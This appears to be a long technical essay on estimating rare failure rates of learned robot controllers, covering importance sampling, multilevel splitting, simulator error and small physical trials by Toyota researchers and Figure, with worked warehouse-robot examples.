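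*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a search program that chooses what the surroundings of the system under test do at each time step. For a robot, the choice might be a worker's next movement or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies the choice, lets the system respond, and returns the probability of that choice and whether a failure has occurred. Reinforcement learning trains the search program with a reward that depends on both results. The program needs no access to the system's internals, so the method works on both neural networks and hand-written code.

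Suppose the search finds that the warehouse robot hits a worker who steps out from behind a rack just as its depth camera loses several frames. If these events occur independently, the first in one run in 200 and the second in one run in 10,000, the combination has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per run. The robot's failure rate in the simulator is at least this high, since other sequences may also end in a collision. If there were 400 others, each half as likely, the robot would hit someone about once in 10,000 runs, or 200 times as often. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the program may have missed some failures.

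Lee also describes a variant that searches for failures in one system that do not occur in another. A robot maker could use it after each software update to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not. The maker would then know what to investigate before reusing evidence from the old version, though such a failure would not prove that the new version is worse overall.

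### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate by simulation is to draw scenarios at their natural frequencies and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the relative standard error (the typical error as a fraction of p) after n runs is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, about 100 of which will fail. If each run covers a minute of work, the runs add up to 190 years of simulated time, or 69 days on a thousand simulators running at normal speed. The warehouse target of one injurious failure per million hours is stricter. It equals one failure in 60 million such runs, so the same precision would take six billion runs.

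In importance sampling, engineers make failures more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. They draw scenarios from a changed distribution q instead of the natural distribution P. Each failing run x then counts as P(x)/q(x) of a failure, which is a small weight if q made that run much more likely.

Suppose the robot drops a box on someone only when a worker steps close (one run in 1,000), the floor is wet (one in 100) and the box is heavy (one in 10). If these conditions are independent, the robot fails in one run in a million. The engineers raise the three probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 2/5, so that the robot fails in a tenth of runs. Each failing run has the same weight:

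(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.01 / 0.5) × (0.1 / 0.4) = 0.00001

With equal weights, the relative error is √((1 − 0.1) / (n × 0.1)), so 900 runs bring it down to 10%. About 90 of those runs fail, which gives an estimate of 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million. Plain simulation would need over 100,000 times as many runs to reach the same relative error.

Weights are rarely equal in a realistic simulation. The weight of a run is the product of the corrections for every choice that the engineers changed, so small variations multiply. If the correction at each time step averages one and its square averages 1.01, the square of the weight averages about 390 after 600 independent steps, and a few runs with huge weights dominate the result. A good scheme therefore changes as few choices as possible. Training a program to decide which choices to change is difficult because most available data contain little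 information about rare events, as Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

### Failures that the sampling scheme misses

The 900 runs were enough only because the engineers knew which conditions made the robot fail. Suppose the robot also fails in four runs in a million because low sunlight through a loading door blinds its camera, and the engineers, unaware of this, leave the sunlight at its natural frequency. A set of 900 runs then has only a 0.36% chance of including a sunlight failure. The engineers would almost always estimate a failure rate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is five in a million.

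Importance sampling is still correct on average in this example. In the rare set of runs that includes a sunlight failure, that failure has an average weight of one, which pushes the estimate above one in a thousand. These large overestimates balance the many underestimates, but an engineer who runs only one set will probably get an underestimate.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that importance sampling can severely underestimate the probability of failure when it misses some of the ways a system can fail. In their example, a system fails if a normally distributed quantity rises above one limit or falls below another, but the engineers sample only around the upper limit. If the upper limit is five standard deviations above the mean and the lower one is four below it, the true failure probability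 is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate would settle near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low, yet its apparent error after 1,000 runs would be less than 8%.

Engineers can reduce the danger by drawing some runs from the natural distribution. If a tenth of the runs are natural, no weight can exceed ten. But this precaution doesn't find the sunlight failure quickly, because the natural runs would produce only one such failure, on average, in every 2.5 million total runs.

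Arief and colleagues propose to estimate an upper bound instead. They train a neural network to separate failing scenarios from safe ones, and set its threshold so that it may count safe scenarios as failures but never count failures as safe. They then apply importance sampling to every scenario the network counts as a failure, so any error in the network makes the estimate too high. The guarantee requires that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. This assumption is reasonable for braking, since a robot that cannot stop in time at one speed will not stop in time at a higher one. As with harsh physical tests, it is much less reasonable for a learned controller.

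### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose engineers record the shortest distance between the robot's load and a person in each run. They set six thresholds, the last of which is contact, so that a tenth of all runs pass the first and a tenth of the runs that pass each threshold also pass the next. The probability of contact is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

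To estimate the probability of a rare failure, engineers run ordinary simulations and keep those that cross the first threshold. They generate variations of these runs, discard any that no longer cross it, and count how many of the rest cross the second threshold. They repeat this up to the last threshold, then multiply the fractions of runs that crossed each of the six thresholds. If the runs within each stage were independent, 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, would give a relative error of 10%. In practice, variations resemble the runs they came from, so engineers need more runs. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof that the method remains efficient given this resemblance.

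Splitting does not require engineers to know in advance which conditions cause failures, but it does require a measure that changes gradually as a failure approaches. Distance to a person is a poor measure for some failures. A robot that mistakes a worker for a stack of cartons may keep well away from her until it suddenly turns and swings its load into her. At the first distance threshold, the engineers would discard most of the runs that could lead to this collision, because the robot would still be too far from the worker.

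### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for the largest or smallest values in a series of observations. Engineers can use it to estimate how often collisions occur from near misses in simulation or real operation. For car crashes, He and colleagues describe applying it to post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A small positive value is a near miss, and a value below zero indicates a crash.

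Under certain conditions, the smallest gaps from many equal periods follow a generalised extreme value distribution, a family of curves with three parameters for location, scale and shape. Engineers fit the curve to the gaps they have observed and extend it to zero. Suppose that the robot's smallest gap each day has a location of two seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds. With shape parameter ξ, the probability of a collision on a given day is

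1 − exp[ −(1 + ξ × 2/0.3)^(−1/ξ) ]

| Shape parameter ξ | Expected frequency of collisions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | one in 165 days |
| 0 (limiting case) | one in 790 days |
| −0.1 | one in 59,000 days |
| −0.15 | never |

A month of daily readings would not reliably distinguish these shapes. He and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the fitted parameters can affect the result and that the theory's conditions may not hold in most practical cases.

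The near misses also have to arise in the same way as the collisions. If the robot sometimes brakes a little late for people it has detected, those near misses are useful evidence about collisions caused by braking too late. They provide little evidence about collisions with people it never detects, because it doesn't brake in response to them.

### Simulated traffic for driverless cars

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) is the best-known application of importance sampling to autonomous machines. The study put a driverless car in simulated traffic built from records of human driving. The surrounding cars mostly drove as the recorded people had, but at selected moments a trained neural network made a selected car do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. The importance weights then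 corrected for these manoeuvres.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such a network because nearly every moment in traffic is uninformative about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the rest together. This removed 99.3% of the time steps in a preliminary experiment, and the network learned to cause crashes that the ordinary method had not produced.

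In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Simulation with ordinary traffic needed 190 million tests to bring the margin of error down to 30% of the crash rate. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes occurred in about one test in 310 with the trained traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million with ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate within the precision of the experiment.

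In one version of the training, the network learned from traffic that it was controlling, and the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low, even though crashes became more and more common during training, which looked like progress. The researchers found the error by comparing the estimate with results from ordinary simulated traffic, and corrected it by using a fixed rule to collect the training data. A developer who adopts the method to avoid hundreds of millions of ordinary tests will not have that comparison, so needs some other check on the estimate.

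Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. With ordinary virtual traffic, each track would have needed an estimated 20 million tests or more. A robot maker could similarly run a real robot on a real floor among virtual workers. This would test the robot's real motors, balance and delays, but it would be a limited test of whether its sensors would detect a person.

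The speed-up applies to estimating the crash rate in the simulated traffic. The study focused mainly on how other vehicles move and the shape of the road, and left conditions such as weather for later work. If the simulated traffic contains too few of some dangerous situations, the faster method will still give the wrong crash rate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since turned the approach into a test for outside assessors in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, first circulated in 2025. The car has to handle set scenarios of varying risk, much as in a human driving test. The assessors then use importance sampling to estimate its crash rate in simulated traffic. They don't need to know how the car's software works, so they can apply the same test to different manufacturers' cars.

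The set scenarios include ordinary driving because learned systems may fail there too. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of driverless-car crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that a search limited to extreme scenarios would miss many failures, although it does not show that ordinary conditions are especially risky, since most driving takes place in them.

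The controller itself can also add randomness. Many learned controllers choose their actions partly at random, so the same scenario can end safely once and badly the next time. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) developed an importance sampling method for this problem. They alter the weights of a copy of the network until the rare event becomes common, run the copy, and correct the estimate for the change. They tested the method on language models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events for which they had independent probability estimates, some as rare as one in a billion. A robot's actions also affect what its sensors pick up next, so applying the method to a robot would require a good simulator as well.

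### Errors in the simulator

These methods estimate how often a simulated robot fails in simulated surroundings. Both may differ from the real ones, and none of the methods corrects the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, surface textures, friction and contact physics as common sources of error for robots that handle objects. Even physical trials repeated from the same starting position can turn out differently, because a learned controller may react to changes in lighting or placement too small for the engineers to control.

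Developers increasingly use learned simulators, called world models, which predict the next camera images from the robot's commands. They are quicker to set up than simulators based on equations of motion, but contact is still difficult to predict. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that predictions from one such model, Ctrl-World, agreed with real results on whether a robot followed its instructions, but underestimated how often it completed the task because of errors in contact and motion. Contact errors could also make a robot look safer than it is, for example if the model underestimated how hard a gripper presses on a hand.

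Many checks of simulators test whether they rank controllers correctly. *Physical AI* describes a study that used over 1,600 physical trials to assess how well a simulator based on the video model Veo ranked eight versions of a controller and detected safety violations. The trials covered five tasks for two-armed robots. A correct ranking helps a developer choose the best version, but a safety case needs that version's failure rate, and a simulator could rank all eight correctly while underestimating every failure rate by a factor of ten. Agreement on common outcomes is also weak evidence about rare ones. A simulator that predicts the number of dropped boxes to within 5% may still not include low sunlight, so it would miss any failures that low sunlight causes.

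### Combining simulated and physical trials

Badithela and colleagues use a small number of physical trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, is based on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Engineers choose a random sample of situations, simulate them all, and carry out physical trials in a random few. In its simplest form, the estimate is

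average score in the extra simulations + average of (physical score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose the warehouse robot succeeds in 92% of 2,000 extra simulations. In 60 situations that engineers both simulate and set up physically, it succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 80% of the time in the physical tests. Subtracting this 10-point gap from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 82%. The method gives a confidence interval that is valid no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, though a less accurate simulator makes the interval wider.

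The researchers tested two learned controllers on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One controller had learned from 200 demonstrations to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. Each object's score was the average of five physical attempts. The other controller was a version of π₀, a general-purpose robot model, fine-tuned on seven objects.

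| Controller and starting positions | Paired evaluations | Extra simulations | Correlation of physical and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, five positions | 60 | up to 700 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 60 | over 2,100 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | 60 | not decisive | −0.05 | none |

For the tomato controller, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are modest gains for hundreds of extra simulated objects. Simulation helps only if the difference between the physical and simulated scores varies less than the physical scores. If both kinds of score vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Simulation did not help in the three easier positions because the simulated scores could not predict which physical attempts would go badly.

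More simulation does not remove this limit. When the researchers reused objects to reach 50,000 extra simulations for π₀, SureSim's gains levelled off within the first 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired evaluations. A rival method based on control variates sometimes gave narrower intervals, but in tests where the true average was known, adding simulations could reduce the share of intervals that contained it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to delicate handling tasks, using simulated scenes built from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting.

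These methods estimate average performance but help much less with rare injuries. Suppose 60 paired trials produce no hazardous failure, either physically or in simulation. By the rule of three, failures that the simulator does not reproduce could occur in up to 5% of physical trials, and a billion more simulations would not lower that bound. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million physical trials, unless the maker has other reasons to believe the simulator reproduces every important kind of failure.

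### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Feng, Liu and colleagues propose to deal with simulator error explicitly. They think complex robots cannot be proven safe in every possible scenario, because the calculations become too large or the assumptions too cautious to be useful. Simulation alone offers no guarantee and may underestimate the risk, while enough physical testing would cost too much and endanger people. They argue for "provable probabilistic safety", proving that the failure rate is below a stated threshold and then lowering the threshold as the system improves.

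Their main theorem bounds the real failure rate by four terms:

failure rate ≤ simulated failure frequency + statistical error + robot-model error + environment error

The statistical error is the difference between the failure frequency observed in a limited number of simulated runs and the rate that endless runs of the same simulator would give. The robot-model error is the change in the failure rate when the real robot replaces the simulated one in simulated surroundings. The environment error is the further change when the real surroundings replace the simulated ones. If the observed frequency and these three errors add up to less than the threshold, the robot meets it.

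To prove the inequality, He and colleagues write the real rate as the simulated frequency plus three differences, then replace each difference by its absolute value. The inequality therefore holds for any simulator, though a very poor one has large error terms. Finding upper limits for those terms is difficult, and the paper defines the robot-model and environment errors without bounding them. It suggests comparing physical with simulated trials, and estimating how much more or less common each scenario is in reality than in the simulator.

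A small error in how often the simulator produces a rare situation can exceed the margin left for it. Suppose the threshold is one failure in a million runs, the simulated failure rate is 0.2 in a million, and the statistical error is at most 0.1 in a million. This leaves 0.7 in a million for the other two errors. Suppose also that the robot hits half of the workers who crouch behind a pallet as it turns. If this situation occurs in two runs in a million in the warehouse but only 0.1 in a million in the simulator, it alone contributes an environment error of 0.5 × 1.9, or 0.95 in a million, which is more than the 0.7 available.

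The maker could measure such a frequency without risk by filming the warehouse before the robot arrives. If each run represents a minute, the situation occurs about once in 347 days of continuous filming at one place. A hundred cameras at similar places would record about a hundred cases in a year, enough to estimate the frequency with a relative error of 10%. But someone has to know that crouching behind pallets matters, and people may behave differently once a robot is present.

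He and colleagues suggest treating people's reactions to the robot as adversarial. Engineers would assume the worst that people might reasonably do, within limits set by law, regulations and knowledge of the workplace. This avoids having to predict how workers will react, though the resulting failure rate may be far too high to meet the threshold. The maker also has to justify the limits as part of the safety argument.

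Under the proposal, engineers would also formally prove, where feasible, that the robot is safe throughout one set of scenarios, and use simulation only for the rest. If the proven set covers 99% of scenarios, 10,000 runs outside it are as informative as a million drawn from all scenarios. The paper's supplement shows that this reduces the statistical error but leaves the robot-model and environment errors unchanged, because the proven scenarios contributed no failures to either. Formal proof therefore helps most with the error that engineers could also reduce by running more simulations.

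The theorem is useful because it lists what the maker must support with evidence and prevents a tight statistical bound from being used as a substitute for a good simulator. It does not yet provide a proof for any particular robot. He and colleagues also accept that engineers must reverify the threshold after each software update. Importance sampling can speed up the new simulations, but not the physical trials needed to measure the robot-model error.

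## Why test failures of a learned controller are hard to extrapolate

Physical trials check the simulator and provide the most direct evidence of how a learned controller behaves. Engineers can extrapolate from leg joints broken in tests to failures in the field when four conditions hold: the failure mechanism is the same in both, damage grows with load, the engineers know the field loads, and the specimens represent the product. A trained network can meet the last condition almost perfectly because every robot can run an exact copy of the tested weights. It meets the other three much less well, and using exact copies creates a separate problem.

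### No single scale of difficulty

A joint that survives a load of 300 Nm will normally survive 200 Nm, so one hard test covers many easier ones. To test a learned controller this way, engineers would have to know which situations are harder for it, and their guesses can be badly wrong.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, trained a robot arm to pick up blocks, plush toys, cans and artificial fruit, using more than 3,000 demonstrations. In normal conditions, the arm succeeded in about 65% of attempts. A person standing closer to the table than in any demonstration hardly affected this rate, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut it to about 10%. An engineer might well have predicted the opposite, because the demonstrations included objects at many positions on the table.

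A harsher test can hide a failure. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, studied controllers trained on hundreds of tasks and then trained further on one. In simulation under ordinary conditions, one of these controllers turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of runs. Its most common failure was that the arm never left its starting position, which happened in 89 of 200 runs. The researchers then changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. This lowered success on most tasks, but they no longer saw the arm freeze.

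Some test conditions can still be ranked by how much they demand of the robot. A faster robot needs more distance to stop, and a heavier box needs more motor torque whatever the software does. Engineers can test these conditions at their extremes, but they also have to check that the controller behaves the same way across the range. A robot might carry a 20 kg box safely but drop a 5 kg one because the lighter box has a glossy surface that was rare in training.

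### Small changes and hidden causes

At each instant the Toyota controllers received up to six camera images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 900,000 colour values. In situations that fall between those in the training recordings, a network's commands depend on how its weights happen to combine, and a small change in the images can change the action greatly. If a carton lies in the robot's path, for example, and the demonstrators passed such cartons sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a slight shift in the shadows may make the controller go right instead of left. This is harmless unless someone is standing on the right.

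The controller can also act differently on the same images. The Toyota controllers were diffusion models, which refine random numbers into a movement over several steps. *Physical AI* points out that changing how often the controller issues commands, or how many past images it uses, changes the system being tested. A faster processor could therefore make earlier trials less relevant even if the weights stayed the same.

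Engineers can often tell from a fracture surface whether two gears broke for the same reason. They have less evidence when a network fails. When one Toyota controller did unusually badly at stacking plates under changed conditions, the researchers watched its behaviour and found no consistent pattern in the failures. With the frozen arm, they could see that it did not move, but that didn't tell them which feature of the scene stopped it. Without knowing that, they can't say how often the same failure would occur elsewhere.

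### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a robot meets in training or testing and those it meets in use. A robot can cause this shift through its own mistakes. Demonstrations come mostly from people who do the task well, so they seldom show a box slipping from the robot's grip or a foot on the edge of a pallet. One small mistake can put the robot in such a situation, where its controller has had little training and is more likely to make another mistake.

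A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a controller issues ten commands a second for a minute, or 600 in all, and in familiar situations it makes a mistake once in 10,000 commands. If each mistake had no consequences, a run would contain 0.06 wrong commands on average. Now suppose that after its first mistake the robot is lost, and every later command is wrong. With ε for the chance of a mistake and T for the number of commands, the average becomes roughly

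wrong commands per run ≈ ε × T² / 2 = 0.0001 × 600² / 2 = 18

This is 300 times as many, although about 6% of runs have a mistake in both cases. Doubling the run length doubles the smaller average and roughly quadruples the larger one. If the robot usually recovers within ten commands, the larger average falls to about 0.6.

The result depends far more on recovery than on accuracy in familiar situations. A developer who compares the network's output with recorded commands measures only ε, because every recording shows a position that a person reached. Short trials can also mislead, because they end before errors can build up. The maker of the warehouse robot could start some trials from bad positions, with the box already tilted or the robot off balance, and record how often the robot recovers.

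Delay makes recovery harder. The Toyota controllers computed a new plan only after the robot had carried out eight commands, which took 0.8 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.1 metres in that time. This hardly matters for a table-top arm, but a warehouse robot that worked this way would need a separate safety function to react between plans.

### A hundredfold rise in the failure rate

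The surroundings can also change the mix of situations. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller has trouble seeing workers through transparent pallet wrap, and it fails in half of the scenarios in which a worker stands behind such wrap. In the maker's test hall this happens in one scenario in a million. A customer who wraps every pallet has it in one scenario in ten thousand. If the controller never fails in any other way, its failure rates are

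test hall: 0.000001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per scenario

warehouse: 0.0001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per scenario

The rate is a hundred times higher in the warehouse, although nobody has changed the robot.

The test would probably not reveal the problem. If each scenario lasts a minute, ten prototypes working 20 hours a day complete a million scenarios in about twelve weeks, with a 61% chance of no failures. If they had no failures, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate per scenario, but the true rate in the warehouse would be about 17 times this bound. The fleet of 100 robots completes 120,000 scenarios a day, so it would have about six such failures on its first day.

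Field conditions also change for mechanical parts. In the earlier joint example, a faster walk that raised the average peak load from 180 to 190 Nm would increase the chance of a break at each peak from 9 to about 30 in 100,000. But engineers know to measure load, so they can record the new loads and calculate the new probability before they release the change. To do the same for the controller, they would first have to know that pallet wrap affects how often it fails.

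Once someone suspects the wrap, the risk is fairly easy to estimate. The maker can place a dummy behind a wrapped pallet a hundred times and see about fifty failures. It can then combine that failure rate with the number of wrapped pallets and workers at each new site to estimate the risk there. The maker learns more about this hazard from a hundred staged runs than from a million unselected ones. The hard part is knowing what to stage, and a trial with no failures doesn't help with that.

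### Identical software on different hardware

The maker can test the same weights that it will ship, which de Havilland could not do with the Comet's cabin. But because every robot runs those weights, a flaw in them affects the whole fleet. If each of 100 robots independently has a 1% chance of a badly cast joint, one robot will have a bad joint on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If there is instead a 1% chance that training has left a dangerous flaw in the controller, the average is still one affected robot, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of all 100. Such a flaw could cause injuries at several sites before the maker has diagnosed the first, for example if shiny packaging triggers it and a supplier introduces that packaging everywhere in the same week. On the other hand, one failure is a warning about every robot, and the maker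 can stop or update them all at once.

Robots running the same software also differ in their hardware, which wears with use. One degree of play in a worn shoulder joint moves the gripper of an 80 cm arm by about 14 mm. Play in a leg joint changes how quickly the foot responds to a command. Because the controller was trained on joints that responded differently, the robot may grip or step inaccurately even though no part has broken. A controller that uses camera images of the gripper may correct some of this error. The Toyota researchers treated even a move to another robot station as a distribution shift and tested it separately.

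Developers try to prepare controllers for such differences. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, describes the network that keeps the company's robots balanced by sending commands to their joints a thousand times a second. Figure trained it in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with widely varied physical properties, so that it would work across the whole fleet. This should help with wear if the variation includes joints near the end of their life. A maker could check by fitting a robot with worn joints from the durability rig and repeating the trials.

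In October 2026 Figure ran a test that combined wear with a working controller. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that a Figure 03 robot connected to a power cable walked on a treadmill for nine days in a row and covered 348 miles in 1.2 million steps. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described the test as a side project meant to push the machine until something failed. Schock's *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* (2026) reports that the robot was still going when Adcock announced the figures. Schock takes the test as evidence of durable joints, not of competence in everyday use.

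Running the real software on wearing joints seems better than cycling a joint alone on a rig. But the warehouse robot in the earlier fatigue example takes 26 million ordinary steps a year, so 1.2 million steps is only about 17 days' work. The test steps were all on a moving belt, with none on a ramp with a full box. Nine days without a fall would support an upper bound on the fall rate of one per 72 hours.

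### What counts as correct

Engineers judge a bracket against a drawing and a required load, but for a learned controller the demonstrations often have to serve as the specification, including any unintended behavior they contain. In some of the Toyota recordings, the robot stood still at the start because the operator was late or the control screen loaded slowly. Controllers trained on these recordings had difficulty starting to move, but standing still was correct when judged against the recordings.

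Someone also has to judge what happened in each trial. The Toyota researchers wrote yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple, and evaluators answered them while watching. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs. They disagreed with the recorded verdict on success in 2.3% of the rechecked runs and with 6.3% of the answers to individual questions. Errors of that size matter little when comparing a controller that succeeds half of the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time. But they would far outnumber hazardous failures that should occur once in a million runs, unless reviewers went over every doubtful run.

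Rules are easier to write for the result of a task than for what the robot must avoid while doing it. A developer can require that the corners of a folded towel meet within an inch. It is much harder to specify how near the robot's elbow may come to a child while it folds, how fast it may move at that distance, and whether those limits change if the child reaches for the towel. Two assessors watching the same video could therefore reasonably count different numbers of hazardous failures.

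### Retraining

The Toyota team tried to fix the slow starts by deleting the motionless start of each recording, up to the point where the gripper had moved five centimetres or turned 15 degrees. In simulation, this helped controllers trained on a single task. Controllers trained on many tasks got worse and more often began a task nobody had asked for, which the researchers called surprising. They eventually used the uncut recordings for the general training and the shortened ones for the later training on individual simulated tasks.

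After finishing their evaluation, the team also found that an error in their code had scaled some of the training data wrongly. In a smaller experiment in simulation, controllers trained with and without the error differed little in ordinary conditions, but the corrected controller did better under changed conditions. The faulty version could therefore easily have passed a check limited to ordinary conditions. Because of the cost, the team did not repeat the physical trials with the corrected controller.

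Retraining can also have good side effects. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of extra demonstrations in each of three conditions that their controller handled badly: blue light, a blue table and a changed table height. After retraining, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under other light and table colours for which they had collected no new demonstrations, and performance in normal conditions improved too.

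A maker therefore can't assume that retraining will harm unrelated behaviour or that it will leave it unchanged, and finding out takes many runs. Suppose that in an unrelated task the old version fails once in 1,000 runs and the new one twice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about 23,500 runs of each version. If a run takes a minute, ten prototypes could do that in about two days per version. If the rates are one and two in a million, engineers need 23.5 million runs of each, which would take the same prototypes about four and a half years per version.

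Even repeating the same training may produce a different controller, because the process includes random choices. The Toyota researchers note that their uncertainty estimates apply to the individual trained networks they tested and do not account for this variation. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about the training process than about the network that was tested.

### How many runs the trials contain

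Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues observe in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) that researchers commonly evaluate robot controllers with fewer than 50 runs and report only the average. Their method gives a confidence bound on performance and calculates the fewest runs needed for a bound of a chosen tightness. It requires no knowledge of how the controller, the hardware or the physics behave. The bound holds only for the environment in which the runs took place.

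Chance alone adds considerable uncertainty to test results. *Physical AI* calculates that a controller that succeeds in 20 out of 20 attempts could have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, the lower bound of a two-sided 95% interval. Engineers need about 356 independent runs of each controller to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. The survey also describes an audit of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot handling. The audit found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

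Toyota's study is one of the most careful of its kind. The team trained general controllers on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with controllers trained on single tasks, in 1,800 physical runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The physical comparisons used 50 runs for each combination of task, controller and condition. Evaluators did not know which controller was running, and the order was random. They used a faint picture of the intended scene, laid over the live camera image, to put every object back in the same place. The tasks ranged from placing a kiwi in the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple and then wiping the knife.

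The researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50%, because differences between controllers show up best there. This suits a comparison of training methods, but the absolute success rates are little evidence of how such a robot would do in ordinary work. The researchers also tried many changed conditions informally and left out those that caused failure in a large share of starting positions, since runs that nearly all fail do not help to compare controllers. The omitted conditions would be among the most interesting for a safety case.

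In September 2026 Figure published a trial of a new controller, Helix 2.5, in homes that its robots had never seen. Adcock (2026) announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had not trained the robots in any of them. The robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company fixed the scoring rules beforehand and used one unchanged set of weights per task in all the homes. It also chose the test objects in advance and checked that none had appeared in the training data for the tasks. A half-finished task counted as a failure, and so did any run in which a person stepped in for safety.

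Levi reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A version without the general training on videos of human activity succeeded in 8.3%. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about five percentage points. But the attempts took place in only 30 homes, an average of 14 in each, and attempts in the same home share conditions such as a cramped bedroom. If the correlation between attempts in the same home were a modest 0.2, the 420 attempts would carry as much information as about 117 independent ones, and the margin would grow to nine points.

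Because this trial used new homes and new objects, it is better evidence about performance in the field than hundreds of extra laboratory runs would have been. For safety, the important number is how many failures were interventions to prevent harm, but the total of 183 may combine these with minor faults such as towels with crooked corners. A safety case needs separate counts of the two. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

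All of these trials are far too small to show that a robot meets a target injury rate. If each run lasts one minute, the warehouse robot's target is one injurious failure in 60 million runs. The table applies the rule of three to each trial as if no run had been hazardous and all runs had tested a single controller, which is generous to the trials.

| Trial | Physical runs | 95% upper bound on hazardous runs |
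|---|---|---|
| One condition in the Toyota study | 50 | 1 in 17 |
| Figure's 30 homes | 420 | 1 in 140 |
| Majumdar and colleagues, all conditions | over 500 | about 1 in 170 |
| The whole Toyota study | 1,800 | 1 in 600 |
| Needed for the warehouse target | 180 million | 1 in 60 million |

Demonstrating the warehouse target would take 100,000 times as many runs as the largest of these studies contains. The studies were designed to find out which training methods work better, not to demonstrate such a target, and a few hundred runs can be enough for that comparison.

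### Figure's endurance run

In May 2026 Figure broadcast a much longer trial, in which its robots took parcels from a chute, found the barcode and laid each parcel barcode down on a conveyor belt. Heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that the company planned an eight-hour shift but continued for 200 hours, with three robots taking turns and no hardware failure. The company counted about 249,560 parcels (Noqta, 2026). Adcock said that nobody steered the robots remotely and that every action came from the Helix 02 network, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*.

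The 250,000 parcels sorted in Figure AI's run probably represent only about 200 hours of robot work in total. The run averaged one parcel every 2.9 seconds. Live in the Future's *Figure AI’s Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* reports that a single Figure 03 averaged 2.83 seconds in a separate contest against a human sorter, so one robot was probably sorting at any moment while the others charged. If no hardware failed in those 200 hours, the upper bound on the hardware failure rate is one per 67 hours. Counting parcels instead of hours gives the same bound, because one failure per 83,000 parcels is one per 67 hours at 1,248 parcels an hour. Even if nothing hazardous happened, the upper bound on the rate of hazardous failures is about 15,000 times the warehouse target.

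The situations were also very similar. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* explains that the belt carried the parcels back to the top of the chute, so the robots handled the same ones repeatedly. If the loop held 500 parcels, they handled each about 500 times. Infobae adds that Helix 02 depended on training data from the places where the robot would later work. The run is thus evidence about a familiar task in a familiar place, where a learned controller should perform best.

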